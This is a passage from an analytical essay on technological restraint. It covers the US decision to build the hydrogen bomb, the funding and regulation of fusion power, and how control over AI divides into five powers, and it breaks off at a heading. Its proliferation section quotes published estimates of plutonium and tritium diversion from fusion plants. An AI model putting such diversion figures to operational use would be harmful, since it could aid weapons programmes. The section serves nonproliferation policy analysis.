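Maas argues that it was easier for a single country or organisation to hold back when the technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution was in charge of it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes the same point about profits: a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a nuclear plant would.

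Examples of everyday regulation don't show that a country will restrain a technology when doing so would put it behind a rival. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity is good at slowing technology down, and cites American rules on drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing. But excessive regulation of hairdressing doesn't make a country fall behind a rival that doesn't regulate it.

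Visibility also affects how easily a technology can be restrained. Korzekwa observes that a nuclear reactor is recognisable early in its construction, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. He adds that restraint on AI might have to work better than restraint on nuclear power ever has. Preventing half of all nuclear plants roughly halves the danger, but if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, stopping most such systems would not be enough.

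The table gives each technology 2 points for each condition that clearly holds, 1 for each that partly holds and 0 for each that does not. The scores are rough judgements, and the conditions come from only a few cases, so the totals are not forecasts. Fusion power looks easier to restrain than frontier AI, though there is much less reason to restrain it.

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI | Fusion power |
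|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Nuclear weapons, because few states could make the material | 1: few companies make advanced chips, but anyone can copy published weights | 1: few groups can build a reactor, but they work in several countries |
| Visible facilities | US nuclear power | 1: large data centres are easy to find, but what they compute is hard to see | 2: a plant is a large and distinctive building |
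| Late payoff | Human cloning | 0: companies already earn billions from it | 2: no plant sells electricity yet |
| Public aversion | Human cloning, nuclear power | 1: many people want limits, but hundreds of millions use it | 0: no mass movement opposes it |
| Good substitutes | US biological weapons, nuclear power | 0: nothing else automates so many kinds of work | 2: there are many other ways to generate electricity |
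| Total out of 10 | | 3 | 7 |

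## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

On 31 October 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi about a hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. He told Fermi, "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it." *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes both this sentence and the next, in which Teller concedes that people could delay the bomb by some years. He saw no point in waiting, arguing that countries would find it easier to agree on international control if they knew exactly how dangerous the weapon was.

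Teller therefore claimed that the bomb was inevitable, but not that it would arrive on schedule. He disagreed with a panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. That September, the panel had advised the government not to develop the weapon. Arthur Compton, another member, wrote that the panel would rather lose a war than win it through the human disaster such a bomb would cause.

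The United States and the Soviet Union both built the hydrogen bomb, although it was a fairly good candidate for restraint, judging by the conditions that had helped elsewhere. They were the only countries that could have built one soon, each could detect the other's tests from a distance, and atomic bombs could do much of the same job.

### What nobody knew in 1949

Physicists envisioned a design they called the Super, which would use a fission bomb to ignite a mass of deuterium. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so the only limit on the explosion was what a plane or ship could carry. But by 1944, scientists at Los Alamos feared that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly to burn. Adding tritium would lower the ignition temperature, but tritium had to come from reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs.

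The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, explained that only a full test could show whether the Super would work, and that designers might need many tests. It still estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

Hardly anyone had been working on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. By Edward Teller's count, three senior physicists had spent a combined eleven months on it between 1947 and 1949. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort on the Super as large as the one that had produced the atomic bomb. The commission asked its advisers for their views on the proposal.

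### The scientists' advice

Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October 1949, with Oppenheimer as chair. None of them supported an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but they did not object to nuclear weapons or fusion research in general. They wanted more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for battlefield use, and they favoured work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

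Six members said the United States should never build the Super. They argued that it would destroy such a large area that using it would mean slaughtering civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building the bomb, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs.

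Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement that condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it, and others would probably detect the test.

The majority thought the United States could safely give up the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did, whereas Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that it would need the bomb if the Soviet Union refused to do the same. Galison and Bernstein notice that neither group explained why the other was wrong. Fermi and Rabi also said that atomic bombs were adequate for retaliation, which makes their condition harder to understand.

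Lee DuBridge, one of the six, later estimated how much the Super would add to American military power. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys

1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area.

DuBridge thought that about thirty atomic bombs would do the same job as one Super against a realistic target. Each Super would use the fissile material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. Building one Super would therefore mean building eight fewer atomic bombs. After allowing for other drawbacks, he put the Super's advantage at two or three to one, which is worth having but far less than the energy of its explosion suggests.

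### The case for going ahead

The five commissioners were divided too. Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, told President Truman in the memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that he and two others opposed development. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. All five accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the United States.

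*Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) argued that the United States must be as well armed as any possible enemy. If it alone gave up the hydrogen bomb, Strauss argued, the Soviet Union might become the only country to have one. He thought Soviet scientists might have started years earlier and be close to finishing. He added that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. This argument is weak, since he was urging a government of believers to build the same weapon.

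His main argument is a good reason not to give up the bomb unilaterally, but it doesn't count against the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed.

Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, rejected the moral case against the Super. He told Truman that one Super might scorch 1,000 square miles, but so might 143 atomic bombs, and he saw no ethical difference between them. His argument is a reasonable reply to people who accepted atomic bombs but opposed the Super. However, it also weakens the claim that the country needed a Super, as long as it had enough atomic bombs and could deliver them.

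### Who decided

Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson had talked to Oppenheimer and could not see how the United States would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by setting an example. The three men met only twice. On 31 January 1950, they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly.

McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described Truman's meeting with his advisers in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked them whether the Russians could build the bomb. They nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. He announced the decision that day. On 10 March, he secretly approved preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to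 make the weapon.

Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable" because of his own inclinations, his concern about public and congressional opinion, and his respect for Acheson. Teller meant something different by inevitability. These factors made Truman's decision easy to predict, but they do not show that a different president with different advisers would have made the same one.

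Very few people took part in the decision. Teller and two other physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, lobbied senators and officials for the bomb. Most of the committee's members went home after their meeting, which Rabi later regretted. When a newspaper revealed the debate in November, Truman forbade officials and advising scientists to discuss it in public. According to Bundy, even George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had.

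Opinion polls suggest that a public debate probably would not have stopped the bomb, but that voters might well have supported offering the Soviet Union an agreement before the United States built it. Around the time of the announcement, 73% of Americans supported trying to build the bomb and 18% opposed it, but they were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement first. By March, 68% wanted to try for one and 23% did not, although most people expected the attempt to fail.

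The commission's memorandum gave Fermi and Rabi's proposal one sentence, so Bundy slightly overstates when he complains that nobody presented such an option to Truman. But he found no sign that any official studied how the pledge would work or asked the two physicists to explain it further.

### From the decision to the tests

The technical problem remained after Truman's order. During 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and by Fermi indicated that the deuterium would not keep burning. Estimates of the tritium required rose so far that Dean, by then the commission's chairman, warned Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 atomic bombs.

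In early 1951, Ulam and Teller found a different design. X-rays from a fission bomb would compress the fusion fuel, making it burn much more readily. Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet". Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who had refused to work on the Super, joined the effort. Fermi opposed the bomb in 1945, supported research on it in 1947, opposed it again in 1949 and then helped with the calculations.

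The American figures in this table come from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons.

| Date | Country and test | Yield in megatons | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | US, Mike | 10 | First test of the Teller–Ulam design; too bulky to use as a weapon |
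| 16 November 1952 | US, King | About 0.5 | Very large bomb using only fission |
| 12 August 1953 | USSR, "Joe 4" | About 0.4 | Fission bomb with layers of fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | US, Bravo | 15 | Hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| March–May 1954 | US, five more tests | 0.1 to 13.5 | Other hydrogen bomb designs |
| 22 November 1955 | USSR | About 1.6 | First Soviet bomb similar to the Teller–Ulam design |

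How close the race was depends on which Soviet test counts. The device tested in August 1953 came nine months after Mike, but it was less powerful than the largest American fission bomb, and its design could not be scaled up as Mike's could. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb comparable to Mike three years after the American test.

### What waiting would have cost

The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if the United States had taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example. In his scenario, the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, then begun a crash programme on the Super after the Soviet test of August 1953.

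In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviet programme would have kept to its actual dates and tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States had taken 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. If it had needed about as long again, it would have caught up in the spring of 1956. York thought that better computers and the results of the boosting tests might have brought this forward to September 1955. The Americans would therefore have finished between two months ahead of the Soviets and five or six months behind them. York thought this gap would hardly have mattered, since a country needs years to turn its first test into a large arsenal.

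He thought a later Soviet bomb was more likely, perhaps in 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists had learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and he suspected that the fallout had given them clues about how it worked.

Evidence that emerged after York wrote makes such a long delay less likely. In 1948, well before Truman's decision, Andrei Sakharov had already proposed the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Veterans of the Soviet programme have said that they learned nothing useful from Mike's fallout and came up with the idea of compressing the fuel with radiation on their own in 1954. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Soviet scientists knew that the Americans had set off far larger explosions than theirs, which may have encouraged them to look for a better design.

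York's worst plausible case is more convincing, because it already assumes that American restraint would not have slowed the Soviet Union. Its American schedule is less certain. Teller and Ulam found their design after a year in which the programme had largely failed, and nobody can be sure that a later programme would have found it as quickly. If a later programme had taken two years longer, the Soviet Union might have been the only country with such weapons until 1958.

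The American stock of atomic bombs would still have been a powerful deterrent. Strauss claimed that the Soviet Union would not have given the United States time to catch up, which Bundy dismisses as "almost surely nonsense". Bundy finds York's case persuasive technically but not politically, because a president who held back would have suffered enormous political damage if the Soviet Union then succeeded. That risk helps explain Truman's choice, but it does not show that holding back would have endangered the country.

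York put the chance that American restraint would have prevented the bomb at much less than even. He argued that a delay might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, that both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, and that even a small chance of an agreement justified a small risk.

### The proposal to put off the first test

Another opportunity came in 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, was serving with Oppenheimer on a panel of State Department consultants. The panel proposed postponing Mike, the first hydrogen bomb test, to leave time for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree not to test such weapons. Before Mike, an agreement would only have required both governments to give up a weapon they did not yet have. Afterwards, the United States would have had a proven design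 and the Soviet Union would have wanted one too.

Bush took the argument to Acheson, who would not try to change the plan. According to Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for this purpose. Truman did hear a separate suggestion to wait until after the presidential election, but he thought this would let politics interfere with national security. The Mike test took place three days before the election.

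A ban on testing would have had to define clearly what it covered. American scientists wanted to test boosted bombs, which also use fusion, and the Soviet layered device fell between a boosted bomb and a true hydrogen bomb. A limit on the size of explosions might have been easier to enforce. For example, a limit of one megaton would have allowed King and the Soviet test of 1953 but prohibited Mike and Bravo. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted either agreement, and Bundy does not claim that he would.

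Later agreements also relied on detecting tests from a distance. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In 1963, the three countries banned all tests except underground ones. In 1974, the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 0.15 megatons, although that treaty did not take effect until 1990. These agreements show that rivals could limit testing even during the Cold War. But all three countries already had hydrogen bombs when they made these agreements, and underground tests let them keep developing new warheads.

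### Was the bomb inevitable?

Teller was probably right that somebody would build the bomb in the end. American and Soviet physicists reached similar designs about three years apart, and Britain, China and France all had hydrogen bombs by 1968.

With different priorities or worse luck, the first hydrogen bomb test could easily have come years later. Fermi and Teller had discussed the idea in 1942, but the American government put very little effort into it for most of the 1940s. Truman's decision led to the bomb sooner, but his order could not guarantee the insight that made it work.

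The case that no single country could have prevented the bomb is much stronger. Soviet scientists were working on it before Truman decided to build it, and American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them. Truman was therefore right to ask whether the Russians could build it, but wrong to conclude from the answer that he had no choice. If York's worst plausible case is roughly correct, the United States could have waited at modest risk, or offered a test ban while research continued.

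It is unknown whether the United States and the Soviet Union could together have avoided building the hydrogen bomb, because neither government asked the other to give it up. Some conditions made restraint look possible, but someone still had to propose it. Mistrust after the Berlin blockade and the Communist victory in China made such a proposal difficult, and secrecy kept the idea from people who might have pressed for it.

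### What government ownership secured

Some people think the important question is who owns a technology, and public ownership of the hydrogen bomb was about as firm as it could be. By law, the US government owned the country's nuclear weapons and the material for them. Truman asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run a plant for making plutonium and tritium, but DuPont did not own what it made. The Soviet state owned its entire programme.

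Government ownership kept hydrogen bombs off the market and put an elected president in charge of using the American ones. No country has used one in war, though this is probably due more to fear of retaliation than to government ownership.

Public ownership did not stop a rival government from building the same weapon. It also did not keep the research secret, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that this helped much with the hydrogen bomb, because the early designs Fuchs had seen were poor. Public ownership left the public with very little say and gave the government power over its critics. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges.

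The United States could not fully predict what its weapon would do. The Bravo test was more than two and a half times as powerful as scientists had expected. Its fallout contaminated people on nearby atolls, some American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The islanders and the fishermen could not vote in American elections.

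## Who pays for fusion power and who regulates it

Hardly anyone wants to stop fusion power. Governments and companies argue about who should pay for it, own the plants and inspect them. People who think technology is inevitable want policy to concentrate on these questions, and fusion is a good test of how much such policy can achieve.

### From governments to private investors

For decades, governments paid for nearly all fusion research. Soviet scientists built the first tokamak in 1958. Their results ten years later led laboratories around the world to adopt the design, as Lashanlo (2026) explains in *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations*. The largest government project is ITER, an experimental tokamak under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it, mostly by supplying parts rather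 than money. Each member may use the technology the others develop, and the ITER agreement has no clause for expelling a member, so Russia has stayed in despite the war in Ukraine.

Private investors now pay for much of the work on fusion power. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, first surveyed fusion companies in 2021, when 35 companies reported raising about $1.8 billion since the 1990s. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reports that the 56 companies in the latest survey raised $4.48 billion in the year to July, which brought the total to $14.24 billion. Four of them (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Proxima Fusion, Helion Energy and Inertia Enterprises) raised just over half of the year's money.

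Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that the $4.5bn was 70% more than the investment of the year before. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the association for the first time included investment in companies that plan to go public.

The $14.24 billion almost certainly includes the earlier $1.8 billion, although World Nuclear News describes it as the total for the six years of surveys. Subtracting the last two years' investment leaves about $7.1 billion, which matches the all-time total the association published in 2024. Companies have therefore raised about $12.4 billion since the first survey.

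In the 2026 survey, 71% of companies expected a fusion plant to be supplying the grid by the 2030s. More than two-thirds already expected this in 2021, although Physics World takes the 2026 figure as a sign of growing confidence. All the companies also have an incentive to sound optimistic to investors. Five have signed electricity sales agreements or similar deals, including Helion with Microsoft and Commonwealth Fusion Systems with Google. These deals show that customers are willing to buy, but not that the plants will work.

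The industry still wants public money. The association's chief executive has called on governments to help with problems all the companies share, such as finding materials that can withstand neutrons and producing enough tritium.

### State-owned companies in a private market

In *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR* (2025), Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that manages Europe's share of ITER, counted 77 companies, which had raised €13 billion (about $15 billion) by September 2025. That is more than the trade association's total ten months later.

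| | Companies | Raised by September 2025 | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | €6.9 billion | €164 million |
| China | 8 | €4.4 billion | €550 million |
| European Union | 8 | €0.7 billion | €89 million |

China probably accounts for most of the difference, since most companies in the association's survey are American or European. Two Chinese companies, China Fusion Energy and NEO Fusion, have each raised €1.9 billion. China Fusion Energy belongs to the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, and Fusion for Energy attributes most of China's recent growth to companies under state control. Fusion for Energy's total for "private" fusion therefore includes a lot of public money.

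The table also understates Europe's commitment. The EU has spent €6.8 billion on parts for ITER, almost ten times what its fusion companies have raised. European manufacturers have learned to make difficult components through this work, but it has not given them a power plant design of their own to sell.

### The merger of TAE and Trump Media

In December 2025, the fusion company TAE Technologies agreed to merge with Trump Media & Technology Group, which runs Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. TAE Technologies (2025) valued the all-share deal at more than $6 billion. Each company's shareholders would own about half of the combined business.

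The merger is not yet complete. Trump Media & Technology Group (2026) announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had declared the registration of the new shares effective on 5 November 2026. Trump Media's shareholders are due to vote on 14 December, and both companies expect to finish the deal by the end of the year. TAE's shares will be listed on the Nasdaq exchange only if the merger goes through, although World Nuclear News writes that they are already listed.

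When Trump returned to office in 2025, he was the media company's largest shareholder through a trust that his eldest son runs. As president, he appoints the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which writes the American rules for fusion plants, and he proposes the government's budget for fusion research. He could therefore gain from decisions that favour TAE over its rivals, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody acts on it.

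The new owners may end up controlling little. El Cronista's *De Truth Social a la energía nuclear* (2026) reports that, according to the companies' own prospectus, no fusion device has yet produced net energy for a sustained period. TAE plans to start building a 50-megawatt prototype in 2026 and to demonstrate fusion energy in 2031, but according to the prospectus, these dates may slip and TAE will need substantial further capital.

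The change of owner would also make little difference to the risk of weapons proliferation. TAE has long aimed to fuse ordinary hydrogen with boron, a reaction that releases far fewer neutrons than fusing deuterium with tritium. If that works, its plants would be a poor source of plutonium.

### Making bomb material with a plant's neutrons

A fusion plant's neutrons could make material for fission bombs, and its tritium could make existing bombs more powerful. Research on some types of fusion could also teach people how hydrogen bombs work.

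The most detailed work on the neutrons is *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, a 2012 study by Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton University. It covers a hidden device, secret production in a known plant, and open production by a government that has thrown out its inspectors. Goldston also works at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a government fusion laboratory, so he has a professional interest in fusion's success.

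For the hidden device, they took the smallest design that other researchers thought might work, which would produce 1.8 megawatts of fusion power. One megawatt sustained for a year releases about 1.1 × 10²⁵ neutrons. If each neutron makes up to 0.64 atoms of plutonium, the yield is 2.85 kilograms. With the device running 85% of the time and the blanket catching 80% of the neutrons, it would make

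2.85 × 1.8 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 3.5 kilograms a year.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. A hidden fusion device would take more than two years to make that much. It would draw about 40 megawatts from the grid, as much as 30,000 American homes, and need large buildings for power and cooling. Its traces of tritium would be detectable tens of kilometres away. Glaser and Goldston conclude that nobody could credibly keep such a device secret.

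The operator of a known fusion plant could try to make weapons material in secret without having to hide the plant itself. Some designs pump liquid lead and lithium through the blanket, and an operator could add coated grains of uranium or thorium, each a millimetre across, to the liquid and filter them out later. Making 8 kilograms of plutonium a year would take about one grain per cubic centimetre, or roughly a billion grains.

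In *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants*, Goldston and Glaser calculate that a detector next to one litre of the liquid would reveal the uranium within minutes. Chemical analysis would also find a thousand grains in the litre. Other blankets contain solid lithium pebbles, so inspectors would have to check each section before workers installed it. The two physicists want experiments to confirm their calculations, partly because the plant's own radiation might hide the signal.

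A government that no longer cared about being caught could work much faster, making about 20 kilograms a week in a large plant with 2,660 megawatts of fusion power. Glaser (2025), in *Panel on Nonproliferation and Safeguards Aspects of Fusion*, gives about 10 kilograms a week for a 1,500-megawatt plant, which is roughly the same rate for its size.

| Method | Uranium or thorium needed | Bomb material produced | Main obstacle |
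|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden device | A secret supply | 3.5 kg a year | The site is easy to notice |
| Secret production in a known plant | 2.6 tonnes | 8 kg a year | A coolant sample reveals it |
| Open production after expelling inspectors | About 500 tonnes | About 20 kg a week | Other countries have time to respond |

The government would first have to gather the 500 tonnes in secret. For comparison, a large fission reactor needs fuel made from about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Loading the grains would then take at least a month, and nobody knows whether such a gritty liquid would flow properly through strong magnetic fields.

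During that month, other countries could disable the plant's power supply or cooling with little risk of spreading radioactive material. That is much harder with a fission plant, whose used fuel already contains plutonium. Goldston and Glaser give the example of North Korea, where heavy bombing of the used fuel would have contaminated a wide area. This advantage of fusion depends on somebody being willing to attack the plant. Without an attack, the country could have enough material for its first bomb less than a week after loading the grains.

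Goldston and Glaser see no credible way for terrorists or other private groups to use any of these methods. The main risk is misuse by the government of the country where the plant stands. Public ownership would not remove that risk and could make misuse easier, because a government that owned the plant would not need a company's cooperation.

### Diverting tritium

A few grams of tritium can boost a fission bomb, though tritium alone isn't enough to make a nuclear weapon. According to the US Department of Energy, a warhead typically holds less than 20 grams of tritium.

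Fusion plants would handle far more tritium. The large plant in the Princeton study would burn about 150 kilograms of it in a year at full power, and its blanket would have to produce slightly more than that. If an operator diverted one part in a thousand, the missing 150 grams would supply at least seven warheads. To notice the loss, inspectors would have to measure the flow of a radioactive gas through a complicated plant extremely accurately. *A new look at non-proliferation for fusion energy* (Hammoud and Khan, 2026) reports simulations in which operators could divert tritium without today's monitoring equipment detecting it.

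Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022) are less worried. In *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, they reply that only a country that already has fission bombs can use tritium to improve them, and that a country with reactors for making plutonium can easily make tritium too. The United States already produces tritium for its weapons in a civilian power station in Tennessee.

This is a good argument about the established nuclear powers, but it is weaker for a country that makes its bombs from enriched uranium and has no reactor suitable for making tritium. About 5% of tritium decays each year, so such a country would need a steady supply, which a fusion plant could provide.

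### Learning weapons physics

Inertial fusion, which usually uses lasers, has more in common with a hydrogen bomb than magnetic fusion does. The American nuclear weapons programme has paid for most of the country's laboratory research on it, because the experiments provide information that scientists could otherwise get only by testing a nuclear weapon, which the United States has not done since 1992.

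China seems to have similar reasons for its interest. According to Lashanlo, it appears to be building a laser fusion centre in Mianyang with an experimental chamber 50% larger than the one at the US National Ignition Facility. She also quotes an American researcher who says China's nuclear weapons laboratory leads several of the country's most advanced inertial fusion projects. Lashanlo works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the National Ignition Facility and competes with the Chinese centre.

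The risk exists even if nobody builds a power station. Hua and colleagues cite the National Academies' *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013), which concluded that research laboratories probably pose a greater risk than commercial plants would. Inspectors, who can weigh plutonium, have no way to measure what a physicist has learned, so they can do little to reduce this risk. Governments can keep some computer programs and fuel pellet designs secret, but the United States had published nearly all its laboratory work on inertial fusion by the mid-1990s. About a fifth of the companies in the 2026 survey use inertial fusion, so more of the relevant skills will probably move into private firms.

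### Inspections or export controls

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In practice, the safeguards cover uranium, thorium and plutonium. A normal fusion plant has none of these in its fuel, so the IAEA has not applied safeguards to fusion reactors.

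Hua and colleagues want to keep fusion plants outside the inspection system. Two of the six authors worked for Helion, the fusion company that has agreed to sell electricity to Microsoft, and another worked for the law firm Hogan Lovells. Helion would save money and time if its plants stayed exempt. But the paper's main legal points are strong. The international lists of exports that require safeguards explicitly exclude fusion reactors, and in 1968 the American ambassador told the United Nations that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not affect controlled fusion. Hua and colleagues think changing the treaty would require a worldwide agreement that is probably out of reach.

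Goldston and Glaser read the treaty differently. It says safeguards are meant to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy to weapons, and they argue that this covers any plant that could make plutonium, even if it has no uranium on the day inspectors visit. They think the treaty would not need amending, though the standard inspection agreements might. Those agreements allow at most one routine inspection a year at sites with little nuclear material, which would be far too few to catch someone adding grains to the coolant.

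The historical record supports Hua and colleagues' account of what the negotiators intended. But the intentions behind a treaty drafted in the 1960s do not determine whether inspections would be useful in the 2030s.

Hua and colleagues would rely on export controls instead. Governments already require licences to export tritium, enriched lithium and equipment for producing tritium, and they can block sales to suspicious buyers. Hua and colleagues also suggest building controls into the machines, such as a remote off switch, parts that fail without regular replacement, and sensors that shut the plant down if they detect bomb material.

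Export controls work best when only a few countries make the equipment and buyers cannot copy it. They do nothing about a country that builds its own plant, as China and the United States intend to. They also apply mainly at the time of sale, but a buyer might decide to make weapons twenty years later. A remote off switch could help then, but few governments would want a foreign company to be able to turn off their electricity.

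In *Is Fusion Energy Proliferation Resistant?*, Chew and Ngo (2026) also consider fusion largely safe, because they think only a specially designed facility could make bomb material. This claim conflicts with the Princeton calculations, in which an operator misuses an ordinary power plant by adding grains to its coolant. Ngo directs an energy research centre for the government of Singapore, which has an agreement with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to develop fusion technology.

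Hammoud and Khan, both at the University of Manchester, see gaps between the existing rules. A commercial plant will have a powerful neutron source, tritium, deuterium and lithium-6 on one site, and no current framework covers the combination. No British regulator is responsible for preventing the misuse of fusion technology. They want the government to set up a group of fusion engineers, safeguards specialists and regulators while designs are still flexible, and they say this would not require a new treaty. They do not say in their article who funded the work. The university's nuclear research institute published their full paper, and some of the institute's staff could be asked to advise such a group.

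Similarly, Glaser recommends choosing designs that make military use difficult, planning plants with inspections in mind, and bringing in the IAEA early.

Despite their different conclusions, both sides want detectors in fusion plants. Hua and colleagues also accept that the IAEA could take samples at suspicious sites under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The two sides disagree mainly about who should see the results. A system that reports only to the national regulator can catch a dishonest company but not a dishonest government. Regular international inspections are therefore worth having even if they rarely find anything, particularly since sampling the coolant should cost little compared with building the plant.

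### The American rules

In January 2023, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its commissioners three options for regulating fusion plants: treat them like fission reactors, apply the rules for by-product material, or combine the two approaches according to the hazards of each design. By-product rules cover the radioactive materials that hospitals, factories and universities use. The staff recommended the combination, but in April the commissioners chose the by-product rules alone. In 2024, Congress wrote this approach into law and classed fusion machines as a type of particle accelerator.

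The final rule is not yet in force. The NRC published a proposed version on 26 February 2026 and took comments until 27 May, according to its *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status* (2026). In *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), Clean Air Task Force expects the final version in 2027, and the law requires it by the end of that year. Companies do not have to wait, because several states already regulate fusion machines under the existing rules.

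State governments will probably license most fusion plants. About 40 states have agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that let them regulate radioactive materials themselves. World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) reports that Tennessee adopted its own framework for fusion machines in June.

Under the draft guidance, an applicant would mostly have to explain how it will handle radioactive material, and the regulator would not independently check the whole design. A plant with more than about 2 grams of unsealed tritium would have to either show that an accident would not expose anyone outside the site to more than 1 rem of radiation or prepare an emergency plan. One rem is a little more than the average American receives from all sources in a year and a half. Regulators can add conditions to any licence.

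This is a reasonable way to protect people who live nearby, since a fusion plant cannot melt down as a fission reactor can. But the 2-gram threshold addresses the risk of accidents, not weapons. The rules do not provide for international inspectors, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department generally regulates exports of fusion equipment, rather than the NRC. The American approach is therefore close to what Hua and colleagues recommend.

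Accounting for tritium is still under discussion. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC opens comment period for fusion regulatory changes* (2026) lists it among the subjects the agency wanted comments on, along with a possible increase in the amount of material that can go missing before a company has to report it. A higher threshold would spare companies from reporting every small measurement error, but it would also make it easier to divert the few grams of tritium that a warhead needs.

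### What funders and regulators can decide

Funders have the most influence before anyone builds a plant, because they choose which designs go ahead. A plant's fuel and blanket affect the weapons risk more than its owner does. Private investors have little reason to pay extra for a plant that is easy to inspect, since they would bear the cost while the whole world benefits. Governments could make ease of inspection a condition of their support. Britain, for example, has committed more than £2.5 billion to its 2026 fusion strategy and could require every design it pays for to include places where inspectors can sample the coolant.

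Regulators can refuse a licence, limit how much tritium a plant holds, require sensors in the blanket and block exports. But an American regulator has no authority over a Chinese plant, and no national regulator can be relied on to stop its own government from making weapons.

Funding and regulation cannot guarantee that a fusion design will work, nor can they erase what physicists have learned about compressing fuel. A government that owns a working plant can expel inspectors at any time. Good design and regular inspections can give other countries about a month's warning, but they still have to decide how to respond.

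## What it means to control AI, and when it matters who does

A fusion plant stands in one country, answers to one regulator and does what its operator sets it to do. Control over an AI model is more divided. One company may train the model, another may own the chips, a government may decide where the chips can go, and millions of customers decide what to ask for. Control over AI consists of five powers:

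- *To fund*: deciding which models and data centres get money.
- *To own*: holding the weights and chips, and directing the company that has them.
- *To permit*: allowing, forbidding or setting conditions on training, sale and export.
- *To give access*: deciding who can run a model, and on what terms.
- *To use*: deciding what a model is set to do.

Someone can hold one of these powers without the others. A government that bought every share in an AI company would own its models, but it would not control a foreign rival's models or any weights the company had already published.

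### Who holds each power in late 2026

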